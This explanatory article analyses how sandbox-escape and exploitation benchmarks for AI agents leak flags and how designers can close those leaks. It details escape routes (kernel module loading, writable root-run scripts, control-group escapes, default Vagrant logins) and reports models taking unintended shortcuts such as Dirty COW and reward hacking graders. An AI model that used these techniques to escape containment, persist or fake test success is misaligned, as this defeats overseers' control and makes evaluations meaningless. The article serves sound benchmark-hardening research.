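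According to Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, part of the standard Linux manual, a process with the capability CAP_SYS_MODULE can load and unload modules. In a kernel test, this adds a path with no bug anywhere in it:

- agent's shell → CAP_SYS_MODULE → code in the kernel → flag

The same capability lets an agent escape from a container, because the module loads into the kernel that the container shares with its host. Marchand and colleagues make this the intended route in one task, which they estimate would take a security professional about 30 minutes.

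CAP_SYS_MODULE, like the capabilities that could open ExploitGym's flag disk, works only in the initial user namespace, so an agent that is root only in its own user namespace can't load kernel modules.

Leaving the compiler out of the target is a poor defence, because an ExploitGym agent could use the supplied source code and build settings to compile a matching kernel module in its own container, then send it to the target as data.

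A process without the capability can still cause the kernel to load a module. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for /proc/sys/kernel/*, when a program tries to mount an unknown type of filesystem, the kernel runs a helper program to find and insert the right module. The helper normally loads only modules already installed on the target, so it doesn't expose the flag directly. But the new module may have a flaw that the agent could exploit instead of the intended vulnerability.

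### Closing the module route

Designers can't always ban kernel modules, because the intended vulnerability may be in one. Competition authors often write a small faulty driver as a module, and many real drivers and network protocols are modules too. The four main ways to stop the agent from loading its own modules differ in how much they interfere with a vulnerable one.

The most drastic option is to build the kernel without module support. Packt's *Disabling kernel modules altogether*, a section of a book on kernel programming, warns that this decision is permanent. The designer then has to compile the vulnerable code into the kernel, which changes the kernel being tested. Wang and colleagues report that changes to a kernel's version or configuration can greatly alter its behaviour, so an exploit for the original build may need reworking. They would also have to rebuild their kernels, which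 they take ready-built from kernelCTF and from syzbot, Google's automated kernel-testing service.

Removing module support can also make the test harder by accident. Kernel exploits often finish by overwriting the stored path of the module-loading helper so that the kernel runs the attacker's program as root. That path setting exists only in kernels built with module support, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_sys_kernel(5)*.

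A designer can instead make the kernel load only modules signed with a trusted key. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility*, the designer can set this when building the kernel or, if the kernel already supports signing, at boot. The designer must then sign the vulnerable module too, and stripping its debugging information afterwards breaks the signature.

The greater danger is that the agent finds the private key. By default, the build generates a key and leaves it in the kernel's source tree, and kernel tests often give the agent the source. An agent that has both the key and CAP_SYS_MODULE can sign and load its own module. The Linux kernel documentation therefore advises destroying the key or moving it somewhere secure. Using one key for a whole benchmark is also risky because an agent might be able to load a vulnerable module from another task.

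If module signatures are optional, the kernel accepts an unsigned module but marks itself as tainted. The mark records that an unsigned module was loaded but doesn't prevent the leak. It is also useless if the designer's own vulnerable module is unsigned, because the kernel will already be tainted before the agent starts.

Another option is to disable module loading once the target has started. Linux has a switch for this, which only a reboot can reverse, according to ATO Pathways, a site that republishes security configuration rules. Cook (2017) confirmed in *Re*, a reply on a kernel mailing list, that the switch stops both explicit and automatic loading.

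The start-up script therefore has to load the vulnerable module and its dependencies before using the switch. This step is easy to miss if the kernel normally loads the module on demand, and the task is impossible without it. Once the switch is set, flaws that appear only while a module is loading or unloading are also unreachable. The Linux kernel documentation describes a companion switch that disables kexec, a feature that replaces the running kernel with another. Without that switch, a process with CAP_SYS_BOOT could use kexec to start its own kernel.

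Removing CAP_SYS_MODULE from the agent's process changes the test the least, because the vulnerability and the kernel stay the same. Root loads the vulnerable module at start-up, and the agent attacks it through whatever interface the module offers to ordinary users. But a process can regain a dropped capability by running a set-user-ID-root program, which runs as root no matter who starts it. The designer should also remove the capability from the process's bounding set, which limits what the process can gain this way.

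Removing a privilege blocks an unintended route only if that route needs the privilege. In one SandboxEscapeBench task, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored the intended kernel flaw and used an older one, Dirty COW, to become root in its container. It then used control groups, a kernel feature for managing processes, to run a script on the host. Marchand and colleagues responded by removing CAP_MKNOD, the privilege to create device files, but none of the route's published steps creates one. They kept CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which the route did use, because the intended solution also needs it. Based on the published steps, the change does not seem to block this route.

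For most tests, it is probably best to remove CAP_SYS_MODULE and disable module loading once the vulnerable module is in place, since neither step changes the kernel's build. A tester can check this by trying to load a harmless module built for that exact kernel, first from the agent's account and then as root. Both attempts are necessary because, according to Linux man-pages' *init_module(2)*, the kernel returns the same error for a missing privilege and for disabled loading.

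### Files and settings that root trusts

In a typical small kernel test, root runs a start-up script that loads the vulnerable module and opens a shell for the agent's ordinary account. When the agent exits the shell, the script continues as root, usually to shut the machine down. If the agent can change the script, or a program the script runs later, it can insert its own commands and exit the shell, and root will then run them. Write access to the program's folder is normally enough, because it lets the agent replace the program.

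Wrong ownership inside a boot archive can cause this mistake. The archive records each file's owner as a number. A designer who unpacks an archive as user 1000, edits it and repacks it may make user 1000 the owner of every file. Many Linux systems give the number 1000 to their first ordinary account. If the agent's account in the guest is also user 1000, the agent owns the start-up script, the system programs and any flag file in the archive. A flag that only its owner can read then looks safe in a quick check of permissions, even though the agent can read it.

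Editing a file that root runs can also be the last step of a real exploit. SandboxEscapeBench has tasks built on Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe, two kernel flaws that let a process overwrite files it is only allowed to read. An agent can use either flaw to change a script that the host's root account runs on a schedule. In another task, the designers deliberately give the container write access to the host's configuration folder, so the agent can change such a script directly. Marchand and colleagues estimate that each task with a kernel flaw takes one to two hours and the one with the writable folder takes less than ten minutes. If a designer left that folder writable by mistake in the Dirty Pipe task, the harness would record an ordinary file edit as a kernel exploit.

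The fix is to make root the owner of everything in the archive except the agent's own files. A tester should then log in to the running target as the agent, list every file and folder the account can change, and compare that list with everything root runs, including anything it runs after the agent's shell closes.

Some kernel settings, which Linux presents as files, need the same protection. One sets the path of the module-loading helper, and another can name a program to receive the memory of a crashed process. The kernel normally runs both programs as root and outside any container, so permission to change either setting is effectively root access. The risk is greatest in containers, because the agent is often root there and a read-only mount may be the only thing protecting the settings.

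A designer should keep both settings read-only for the agent. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an empty helper path turns off automatic module loading, and a build option can replace the path with a fixed one. In a kernel test, though, fixing the path may block real exploits. Wang and colleagues report that agents used the stored values of both settings when they bypassed kernel address randomisation, a defence that hides the kernel's location in memory.

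Linux can also present the machine's memory as files. An agent that can read them may find the flag there, even if it can't open the disk where the flag is stored. Linux man-pages list access to these files under CAP_SYS_RAWIO, so the designer should remove that capability and hide the files from the sandbox. The tester can then check this by trying to open them from the agent's account.

### ExploitGym's flag helper

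ExploitGym has 520 tests of ordinary programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg, and protects their flags differently from the flags in its kernel tests. Each vulnerable program runs in its own container as "nobody", an account with very few privileges. The container also holds a set-user-ID-root helper, like the one in the V8 tests, that prints the flag.

The helper makes it harder to pass with a flaw that only reads files. Many programs will open a file that an attacker names, sometimes through a normal feature, which would be enough if the "nobody" user could read the flag. With the helper, the agent has to make the target start a program. In a V8 test, GPT-5.4 did this by corrupting the engine's memory and redirecting a function call to a library function that runs commands, with the helper as the command.

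Wang and colleagues describe the flag as reachable only through genuine code execution in the target process. For that to be true, all of these conditions must hold:

- The agent can reach the target's container only through the vulnerable program's input.
- Neither the program nor anything that handles its input will start other programs on request.
- No other process in the container runs the helper on the agent's behalf or puts its output where the agent can read it.
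- The target program cannot read the flag, or any copy of it, without the helper.
- The helper has no flaw of its own and ignores anything its caller controls, such as arguments and environment settings.

Even then, a captured flag shows only that the agent made the target start one chosen program as "nobody". The helper supplies the root privileges, so the agent hasn't shown that it can become root. This may be a reasonable definition of code execution, but it requires less than full control of the container.

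Other programs could also call the helper, most likely the wrapper that passes the agent's input to the vulnerable program. If the wrapper builds a shell command from a file name that the agent chose, the agent may be able to add the helper to that command. A remote login service or a scheduled script that the user "nobody" can edit could also start the helper. A health check could run it to confirm that the flag is present, and if the check writes the result to a public log, the agent can read it there without calling anything. ExploitGym's controller should accept only reset requests from the agent. Wang and colleagues report no case of any of these leaks.

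A designer can make the helper record the chain of processes that led to each call, in a log that the "nobody" user can't change. A call from a login service would then stand out. But a normal feature of the target that starts programs would leave much the same chain as a real exploit, so the log can't replace a check of the target's features. ExploitBench, another exploitation benchmark, objects to flag helpers and tests the exploit's effect directly.

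### SandboxBench's escape markers

The UK AI Security Institute's *SandboxBench*, part of its Inspect Evals collection of ready-made tests, uses markers for many of its challenges. It is a different benchmark from SandboxEscapeBench.

In the container escape challenges, the agent must write a particular line of text to a particular file on the host. A verifier in a separate container then checks the file. The text and filename are derived from the challenge's name and are the same in every run.

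The marker file could appear on the host without an escape if the harness shares that host folder with the agent's container. It could also be left over from an earlier run or come from another agent on the same host. New random text for each run would expose a leftover file, but it wouldn't help with a shared folder, because the agent has to know the text and could write it there without escaping. A designer can test for sharing by starting the container without its deliberate weakness, writing the marker everywhere the container allows and checking that nothing appears on the host.

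The published results can't rule out leftover markers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini passed the same five challenges and failed the same two, which could happen if the first model's files stayed on the host and the later models were credited for them. A simpler explanation is that the five challenges were easy enough for all three models, which fits Marchand and colleagues' finding that smaller models often do well on the most direct misconfigurations. The two failures are weak evidence about skill, because one challenge needs build tools that the container lacks and the other depends on an older version of control groups.

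Three other challenges test persistence, the agent's ability to make its access last. The agent adds a scheduled job, a user account or a start-up script, then writes a marker file to report it. None of this requires an escape, and the marker file shows only that the agent claims to have succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute also lists the job, account or script itself as a sign of success. That is better evidence, but it doesn't show that a job or script would run. A test could show this by restarting the system and checking for the job or script's effect.

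The replication challenges ask the agent to create a new container or a modified container image (the template from which containers start). The agent again writes its own marker, which it could do without creating either. A new entry in Docker's own list of containers or images is stronger evidence, if the harness did not create it. Such an entry shows that the agent could control Docker, which is usually enough to escape, but not that it did escape.

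An agent passes a data exfiltration test when data arrives outside the sandbox. It could pass without the intended bypass if the harness left a permitted route to the receiving address, similar to the open route to the forbidden server in CVE-Bench.

SandboxBench uses flags instead of markers in its challenge on moving to a neighbouring container and in its challenges on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Its public documentation includes these flags in full, so they have the same weakness as the handwritten flag in the SandboxEscapeBench trajectory, even in the Kubernetes challenge that places the flag on the host.

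### Summary of leaks and closures

An agent that controls the kernel can erase traces inside the target, so the harness should keep its logs elsewhere. In the table, "trajectory only" means the leak normally changes nothing on the target.

| What is exposed | Access needed | How to close it | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag in a supplied disk image or boot archive | Read access to the file | Build files without a flag; generate one at start-up | Trajectory only |
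| Flag in an overlay or snapshot | Read access to saved files | Save before the flag exists; delete after the run | Trajectory only |
| Flag's disk, through a device file | File permission or a suitable capability | Restrict the device; remove capabilities; use a device cgroup | A new device file, if the agent made one |
| Flag shared with the practice copy | Control of the practice copy | Use different random flags | Correct flag without an attack on the scored target |
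| QEMU monitor | Shared serial line or monitor socket | Disable it or isolate its socket | Keystrokes or connections in harness logs |
| Debugger port | Network access to the port | Leave it out of the scored target | Connection in network logs |
| Docker management interface | Access to its socket or port | Put it where the agent cannot reach it | New containers or entries in Docker's logs |
| File and program functions in d8 | Ability to submit a script | Remove them from the source code | Function calls in the submitted script |
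| Browser debugging interface | Network access to the port | Turn it off or use a private pipe | Connection in network logs |
| Kernel module loading | CAP_SYS_MODULE | Remove the capability; disable loading after start-up | Extra module; possible taint mark |
| Script or program that root runs | Write access to the file or its folder | Make root the owner; check what the agent can change | Changed file, unless the agent restores it |
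| Kernel setting that names a program | Write access to the setting | Make it read-only | Changed setting, unless the agent restores it |
| Machine memory | Readable memory file and CAP_SYS_RAWIO | Remove the capability; hide the file | Trajectory only |
| Flag helper | Any way to start a program in the container | Allow no route except the vulnerable program | Chain of callers, if the helper logs it |
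| Escape marker | Write access to the marker's location | Use a fresh host; share no folder that the verifier checks | File's owner and creation time |

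## The view that a hardened environment makes the flag sufficient

Some designers hold that a matching flag is enough to prove success once they have closed every route to it except the intended exploit. They treat leaks as ordinary bugs to be found and fixed.

The argument rests on the advantages of checking the flag by string comparison. The check takes almost no computation, so a benchmark can score thousands of runs. It also gives the same verdict no matter who runs it or when, so models released months apart can be compared. Judgements about how an agent got the flag are harder to repeat. When Marchand and colleagues used language models to classify their trajectories, the models refused to classify some of them, and the paper names three versions of Claude as the classifier in different places.

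A designer who closes a leak also protects all later runs, whereas a reviewer has to judge every run correctly.

### SandboxEscapeBench's design and results

SandboxEscapeBench, built by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the main example of this approach. For each run, the harness starts a virtual machine, which is the host that the agent has to reach. The harness puts the flag in the virtual machine's filesystem and starts a container inside the machine. The agent gets a command line in the container and a tool for submitting the flag. It knows where the flag is, but not which weakness the designers added. It can connect to the virtual machine and the internet.

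Of the benchmark's 18 tasks, four involve Kubernetes, eight involve the software that starts and confines containers, and six involve the host's kernel. A security expert rated their difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional would need. The easiest should take less than ten minutes, and the hardest should take one to two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently and mostly agreed.

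Every task has a reference solution. Marchand and colleagues gave these solutions to a model to run through the harness, which checked that each task was solvable and that the harness recorded the success. They then gave each model five attempts at each task. Of the 810 runs expected from the original nine models, 803 finished.

They later added newer models. The table gives success rates for the two strongest original models and four newer ones.

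| Model | Token limit per attempt | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
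| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, so Marchand and colleagues call the public benchmark saturated. Part of the improvement probably comes from the larger token limit, since they found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

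The flag can also understate ability. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the agent's own exploit had crashed it. The harness records the same failure for an agent that crashes the target as for one that never finds a way in. Marchand and colleagues defend this scoring by arguing that a crash in a real system would attract attention and end the attack.

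### Four shortcuts and their fixes

During development, models found four unintended ways to get the flag. Two exploited the way Vagrant, the tool that managed the virtual machines, sets up remote login.

Vagrant's standard images have a default account with a well-known name and password. One model connected from the container to the virtual machine's login service, tried a short list of common names and passwords, and got in. It then read the flag like any other file. The designers disabled password login both at build time and at run time.

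These images also accept a login key whose private half is published online. Vagrant normally replaces this key when a machine first starts, but a setting in the benchmark had turned this off. A model identified the key and its download location from memory. The designers removed the setting, so each machine now gets its own key.

Both are grader leaks, with the same path:

- agent's shell → virtual machine's login service → flag

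The fixes give the login service a better secret but leave it reachable from the container. Blocking that connection would also protect against any weak password or key that a later image introduces. The block has to be narrow, because one Kubernetes task requires the agent to reach another service on the host.

One task asks the agent to exploit the kernel's handling of raw network packets. The same kernel had a flaw that was easier to exploit in eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. A model used this flaw to write to kernel memory and change the path of the module-loading helper. The kernel then ran the model's script as root on the host. The designers rebuilt the kernel without the eBPF interface and kept the packet feature that the task needs.

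In another task, Claude Opus 4.5 used Dirty COW instead of the intended eBPF vulnerability. The designers responded by removing CAP_MKNOD, the privilege to create device files.

In these two cases the model exploited a real kernel flaw, so they are substitute vulnerabilities, not leaks. They matter to Marchand and colleagues, whose stated aim is a flag that the model can reach only through the intended vulnerability.

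AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which announced the benchmark in March 2026, mentions one unintended escape path as a sign of how easily gaps appear, even in setups designed by security-conscious teams. That reading is fair, and it is also a reason not to assume that four fixes were enough.

### Whether exact matching prevents reward hacking

Marchand and colleagues write that their binary scoring "prevents reward hacking and ensures outcome validity". Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. All four shortcuts did this, and each returned a valid flag.

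The claim is true of some kinds of reward hacking. An agent can't earn partial credit for apparent effort, and it can't get a wrong answer accepted by arguing for it. DeepSeek-R1's many invented flags all scored zero. But an exact match doesn't show where the flag came from, so the environment has to ensure that the agent can get the flag only by completing the task.

The paper partly concedes this. It calls restricting access to the flag a key challenge, and says the team looks for new shortcuts by analysing the transcripts of successful escapes. This poses a problem for the view that the flag is sufficient, because the designers needed evidence of how agents reached the flag to find out whether it could be trusted. A defender can reply that such evidence is needed only during development, as with debugging, and that the flag is enough afterwards. That reply works only if the fixes hold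 and the search for shortcuts was thorough.

### Whether the Dirty COW fix works

In the Dirty COW run, the agent edited the container's account file to become root there, then escaped through control groups. The security company Spyderbat lists four conditions for that second step in a container that is not fully privileged:

- The agent is root in the container.
- The container has CAP_SYS_ADMIN.
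- No AppArmor profile (a Linux mechanism for restricting programs) prevents mounting.
- The older version of the control-group filesystem is writable in the container.

Creating a device file is not on the list, so removing CAP_MKNOD does not seem to close the Dirty COW route. The container's system-call filter also stays off, and the paper mentions no change to AppArmor or control groups. Removing CAP_MKNOD may close a related route, in which root creates a device file for the virtual machine's disk and mounts it. Marchand and colleagues don't report retrying the Dirty COW route after the change.

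A different kernel would probably have been a better fix. According to the paper, the task uses kernel version 4.4.1, Dirty COW was fixed in 4.4.26, and the intended eBPF flaw was fixed in 4.4.110. A release between those two fixes should still have the intended flaw but not Dirty COW. The designers would have to check that the reference solution works on that release, which could still have other flaws.

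It is unclear whether the open route affected the results. The paper's main text reports no successes by the original models at difficulty 4 or 5, but its full results show Claude Opus 4.5 succeeding in two of five attempts at this task. Those could be Dirty COW runs that the text omits, or the text could be wrong.

The four newer models succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at this task, compared with 13 of 40 at the other two tasks rated 5. This could mean that they used Dirty COW instead of the intended exploit, but the task may also have been much easier than its rating suggests. In the Dirty COW run, the agent had a compiled copy of the intended exploit in a shared folder, and the scored runs may have had it too. Three of the four models also failed every attempt at the benchmark's separate Dirty COW task, so the flaw may not have been an easy option for them. However, that task requires changing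 a file on the host, whereas this route starts with a file in the container. The trajectories would show which exploit the models used.

### How many successes were checked

Claude Mythos Preview returned the flag in 76 of its 90 runs. Marchand and colleagues don't say how many of those 76 they checked for shortcuts. Their AI-judged analysis covered only the original nine models, which didn't include Mythos Preview. The automated checks on the newer models covered measures such as token use, refusals and crashes, none of which shows how an agent got the flag. The paper's general description of its method suggests that someone may have read the successful transcripts by hand.

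It is also unclear how many of the original models' transcripts the AI judge read. The main text says it read one for each pairing of model and task, but an appendix says it read all of them. The full results imply about 224 successful runs, spread over 56 pairings. With one transcript per pairing, the judge can have read at most 56 of those successes, or a quarter, and fewer if any of the transcripts it read came from failed runs.

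One of the judge's questions was whether the agent's solution differed from the reference solution. The judge found such differences for Claude models on a small number of tasks, and the paper treats them as evidence of capability rather than a problem with the data. A different solution could be a harmless variation on the intended exploit, or it could rely on a substitute vulnerability or a leak, and the published summary does not separate these cases.

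None of this shows that Mythos Preview's score is inflated. Its successes cover 18 quite different tasks, and the login leaks should have been closed by then. The claim of saturation is credible if it means that the model captured the flags, but whether it also holds for exploiting the 18 intended vulnerabilities depends on how thoroughly the runs were checked, which is unreported.

### Looking for leaks before release

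The flag can't show whether there is a leak, so a designer who wants to rely on it has to look for leaks first. There are several ways to do this, and they find different mistakes.

Running a reference solution after every fix shows whether the hardening has broken the task, though it doesn't find leaks. For example, the packet exploit still had to work after the SandboxEscapeBench team removed eBPF.

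The next method is to run a solver that has no exploit and check whether it still gets the flag. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends running a "null agent", which gives empty answers, on every task. Any score above zero reveals a fault in the grader. A null agent is too weak for a flag test, because an empty answer never matches a random flag. A better test removes the intended weakness and has a solver search the files, network and devices as hard as it can. In SandboxEscapeBench, that means starting an ordinary, well-configured container in the same virtual machine. Both login leaks would have been available from such a container, since neither used the weakness under test.

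If the solver gets the flag, someone has to read the trajectory to determine whether it used a leak or a real, previously unknown flaw. For a kernel task, this search for leaks needs a patched kernel. A designer can also run exploits against a patched target as part of the scoring.

A solver that finds nothing is weak evidence unless it has tried many times. For a task with no successes in five attempts, Marchand and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 43%. The same arithmetic applies to a search for leaks. The upper end of the interval after *n* failed attempts is

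3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

which is 43% for five attempts and falls below 5% only after 73. Even then, the figure applies only to that solver with that token limit. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at one limit doesn't rule out a vulnerability, and this is equally true of leaks. The newer models had 40 times the token limit of the original ones, so a search with the original models and limit would say little about what the newer ones might find. The solver should be at least as capable as the strongest model the benchmark will score, which also means repeating the search when stronger models appear.

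Designers should also keep a script for every known shortcut and run them all after each rebuild. A new base image can restore a default password, and a copied settings file can turn off key replacement again. SandboxEscapeBench runs on several kinds of virtual machine, both local and on Amazon's cloud service, and each may have its own defaults. Designers should first run each script on the old, faulty version, because a broken script's failure would otherwise look like a successful fix. Running the Dirty COW script after removing CAP_MKNOD would have shown directly whether the fix worked.

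### Automated audits and shared trust domains

Automated tools can search for some of these faults. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which tests a harness by running untrusted code in it and checking for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

BenchJack, the system that Wang, Li and colleagues built, goes further and tries to produce a working cheat. It directs a coding agent to first map how the benchmark runs and scores a task, noting where the grader handles anything the tested agent controls. The coding agent then looks for eight kinds of flaw, such as accessible answers or unnecessary privileges. Finally, it writes and runs an exploit meant to get the highest score without solving any task. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official entry point and can't alter the benchmark beforehand.

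An auditor like this can read the harness's source code, which the tested agent often can't. It could have found the disabled key replacement in the settings file without waiting for a model to output the public key from memory.

Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks. It reported 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. Cheating most often succeeded because the agent and grader shared an environment, or because the grader trusted output the agent could change. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, an agent repairs software, and the harness then runs the tests in the same container as the repaired code. Nothing protects the grader from what the agent controls, so the agent can leave behind a file that the testing program loads automatically and that reports every test as passed.

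Patches did not reliably fix this. A coding agent patched each benchmark, which stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the patched versions. The share of tasks it could cheat on fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which had better isolation to begin with. After three rounds of patching and auditing, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on two.

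These results partly support the view that leaks are ordinary bugs. Repeated auditing seems to work when the agent and grader are properly separated, but if they share a trust domain, the designer has to change the architecture. The results also suggest auditing again after every fix, since blocking the known exploit did not reliably make the benchmark safe.

SandboxEscapeBench does its string comparison outside the virtual machine, so an agent that escapes its container still can't change the verdict. Leaks were still possible because the flag has to be on the machine under attack. A test that runs its grader inside the target is less secure. If the task is to take over a guest's kernel, an agent that succeeds also controls any grader in that guest and can make it report any result.

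None of the ten benchmarks tests exploitation, so it is uncertain how well BenchJack would do on one that does. Its goal would also need adjusting. Breaking into the grader is clearly different from repairing the software on a coding benchmark, but an auditor that attacks the target of an exploitation test to get the flag may have just solved the task. The auditor would need a copy of the target with the intended weakness removed, as the solver without an exploit does.

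## The view that the route must be judged as well as the flag

Other designers accept that hardening can close leaks, but they don't think a flag can show which flaw the agent used. A kernel or browser engine contains undiscovered bugs, so no designer can remove every alternative to the intended vulnerability. On this view, someone has to examine how the agent got each flag before it counts.

ExploitGym is the main example. Its 898 tasks cover V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs from 161 software projects. The agent gets a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, Wang and colleagues withhold the patch to simulate realistic exploitation conditions.

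To succeed, the agent must submit the correct flag, which the harness keeps behind a helper program or on a separate disk. An agent judge must then find that the exploit used the intended vulnerability.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the second requirement. The first is that real software often has several flaws, some of which may be easier to exploit than the intended one or already known to the agent from older versions. The second is that holding the vulnerability fixed makes agents easier to compare and suits defenders, who often want to know how dangerous one particular bug is.

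Sometimes a designer can change the target instead. LoLLMS, one of the applications in CVE-Bench, has several known vulnerabilities in the same version. According to ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0*, the developers changed those challenges so that an agent could not solve all of them at once. This is practical for a few known flaws in one application, but it can't deal with flaws that agents discover themselves, as some did in ExploitGym.

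### What the judge reads

The judge receives the vulnerability description, the triggering input, the agent's full trajectory and the files the agent produced, including the exploit. The judge is a coding agent, so it can open and search files over many steps. Wang and colleagues chose an agent over a single query to a language model because they expected the verdict to need several rounds of searching and reasoning.

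One of their V8 runs illustrates the difficulty. GPT-5.4 started with a five-line input that made a debugging build of V8 stop at an internal check but produced only an ordinary error message on the normal build. The agent worked out that the flaw depended on the type of object involved, and it used a different object to trigger it on the normal build. It worked for 71 minutes, issued 447 shell commands, edited files 21 times and ended with a 229-line exploit.

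A judge that compared only the supplied input with the final exploit could easily conclude that they involved different bugs. To judge correctly, it has to find where in the record the agent connected the two, then check that the exploit works that way. Long records are normal in this benchmark, where GPT-5.5's successful runs averaged 257 model calls.

### Flags and successes

Wang and colleagues report results for seven models, each given two hours and one attempt per task. For these runs, they turned off the targets' standard defences and used access programmes that remove the companies' usual safety filters.

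| Model | Flags | Successes | Successes as a share of flags | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% | Claude only |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57.1% | Codex and Claude |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% | Codex and Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% | Claude only |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 66.7% | Codex and Claude |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36.4% | Codex and Claude |
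| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 77.8% | Codex and Claude |

The paper prints 56.7% for GPT-5.5, but 120 of 210 is 57.1%, the figure in Wang and colleagues' later blog post.

The models captured 575 flags but had only 369 successes, so 206 flags (36%) did not count. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to substitute vulnerabilities. Usually the agent switched to a stronger nearby flaw, as described earlier. More rarely, it decided that the supplied flaw was not exploitable and looked for another by reading the source code or, in a few runs, by fuzzing the target with unusual inputs. In both patterns the agent broke the target, so these were not grader leaks.

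The paper does not report how many of the 206 fit each pattern, and a few could still be leaks. Leaks are possible in ExploitGym, since an agent reverse-engineered answers during the July 2026 run in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The judge's yes-or-no verdict puts a leak and a substitute vulnerability in the same category. Having the judge identify the route would be more useful, because a leak requires repairing the harness, while a substitute vulnerability may only need a separate count.

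Judging the route as well as the flag changes how the models compare. Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5, but had 31% more successes when the route also counted. GLM-5.1 captured more flags than Claude Opus 4.7 but had fewer successes.

The agent's route also affects what the benchmark can show about defences. Wang and colleagues turned the standard defences back on and re-ran only the tasks that had counted as successes. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. These figures don't show how many of the substitute exploits would have worked against the same defences.

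### How accurate the judges were

Wang and colleagues gave the same prompt and files to two judges. The Codex judge was OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.5, and the Claude judge was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6.

To check the judges, two of the paper's authors independently read 59 trajectories that had returned a flag. They labelled whether each exploit reached and triggered the intended vulnerable code, then settled their disagreements. They excluded one that both had marked as unsure. Of the other 58, 30 used the intended vulnerability and 28 did not.

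The Codex judge matched the human label on all 58. The Claude judge matched it on 56, a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (agreement adjusted for chance, where 1 is perfect). In both errors, it accepted an exploit for an unrelated bug.

These results are good, but the sample is small. By the earlier formula for a run of zeros, no errors in 28 negatives is compatible with an error rate of up to 12%, so even the Codex judge might accept about one unrelated exploit in eight.

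The human labels also record only whether an exploit triggered the intended flaw, which is less than the judge has to decide. An exploit could trigger that flaw and still gain control through another. Wang and colleagues also say the judge should reject reproductions of known public exploits, but a copied exploit for the intended flaw would reach the right code and get a "yes" in the audit. This matters most for the kernelCTF tasks, because those entries come with working exploits and write-ups. ExploitGym's network restrictions make it hard for an agent to download one, but the agent could still reproduce one from memory.

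Experts may be unsure about one flag in 59 across the whole benchmark, as they were with the excluded trajectory. If so, about ten of the 575 flags have no clear answer, but the success rule still requires a verdict on each.

Both judges scored all 313 flags from the five models that Anthropic did not run. They agreed on 294 (94%), and human reviewers decided the other 19. The experiments that Anthropic ran, on Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, used only the Claude judge, which had made both errors in the audit. It was therefore the only judge for 262 flags (46% of the total), including those behind the benchmark's highest score. If a second judge had disagreed with it at the same rate as for the other five models, about 14 of Mythos Preview's flags would have gone to human reviewers.

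### Correcting Mythos Preview's count

The audit allows a rough correction. Let *T* be the number of Mythos Preview's 226 flags that really came from the intended vulnerability. Let *a* be the chance that the Claude judge accepts an exploit for an unrelated bug. If the judge never rejects a genuine exploit, it accepts all *T* of those plus a fraction *a* of the rest:

157 = *T* + *a*(226 − *T*)

Solving for *T* gives:

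*T* = (157 − 226*a*) / (1 − *a*)

In the audit, *a* was 2/28, or about 7.1%. That makes *T* about 152, so about five of the 157 successes would be wrong.

The error rate is quite uncertain because it is based on two errors in 28 cases. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion measured on a small sample, runs from 2.0% to 22.6%. Putting those two values into the formula gives a *T* of roughly 137 to 156.

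That range reflects only the small number of negatives in the audit. It also depends on these assumptions:

- The Claude judge was as accurate on Mythos Preview's runs as on the audited ones. Mythos Preview's exploits may be harder to follow, which would make its errors more common.
- Anthropic ran the judge with the same model and prompt as in the audit.
- The human labels are correct.
- The judge never rejects a genuine exploit.

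The final assumption is the weakest. The Claude judge wrongly rejected none of the 30 positives in the audit, but the 95% interval for its error rate extends to 11%. If it wrongly rejected 3% of genuine exploits, the two kinds of error would cancel and the estimate would return to 157. A judge with that error rate would have about a 38% chance of making no mistakes in 30 cases. At 11%, the corrected figure would be about 173, well above the published figure.

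The 19 disagreements provide some evidence on this. Wang and colleagues report that the two judges returned "yes" about equally often in these cases, and that the human reviewers' decisions were also roughly balanced. Suppose, for simplicity, that there were 20 disagreements, and that the Claude judge and the humans each gave ten "yes" and ten "no" verdicts. If the humans overruled *k* of the judge's "no" verdicts, their other 10 − *k* "yes" verdicts must have confirmed the judge's, so they overruled its remaining *k* "yes" verdicts. The judge would then have wrongly accepted as many exploits as it wrongly rejected, whatever *k* was.

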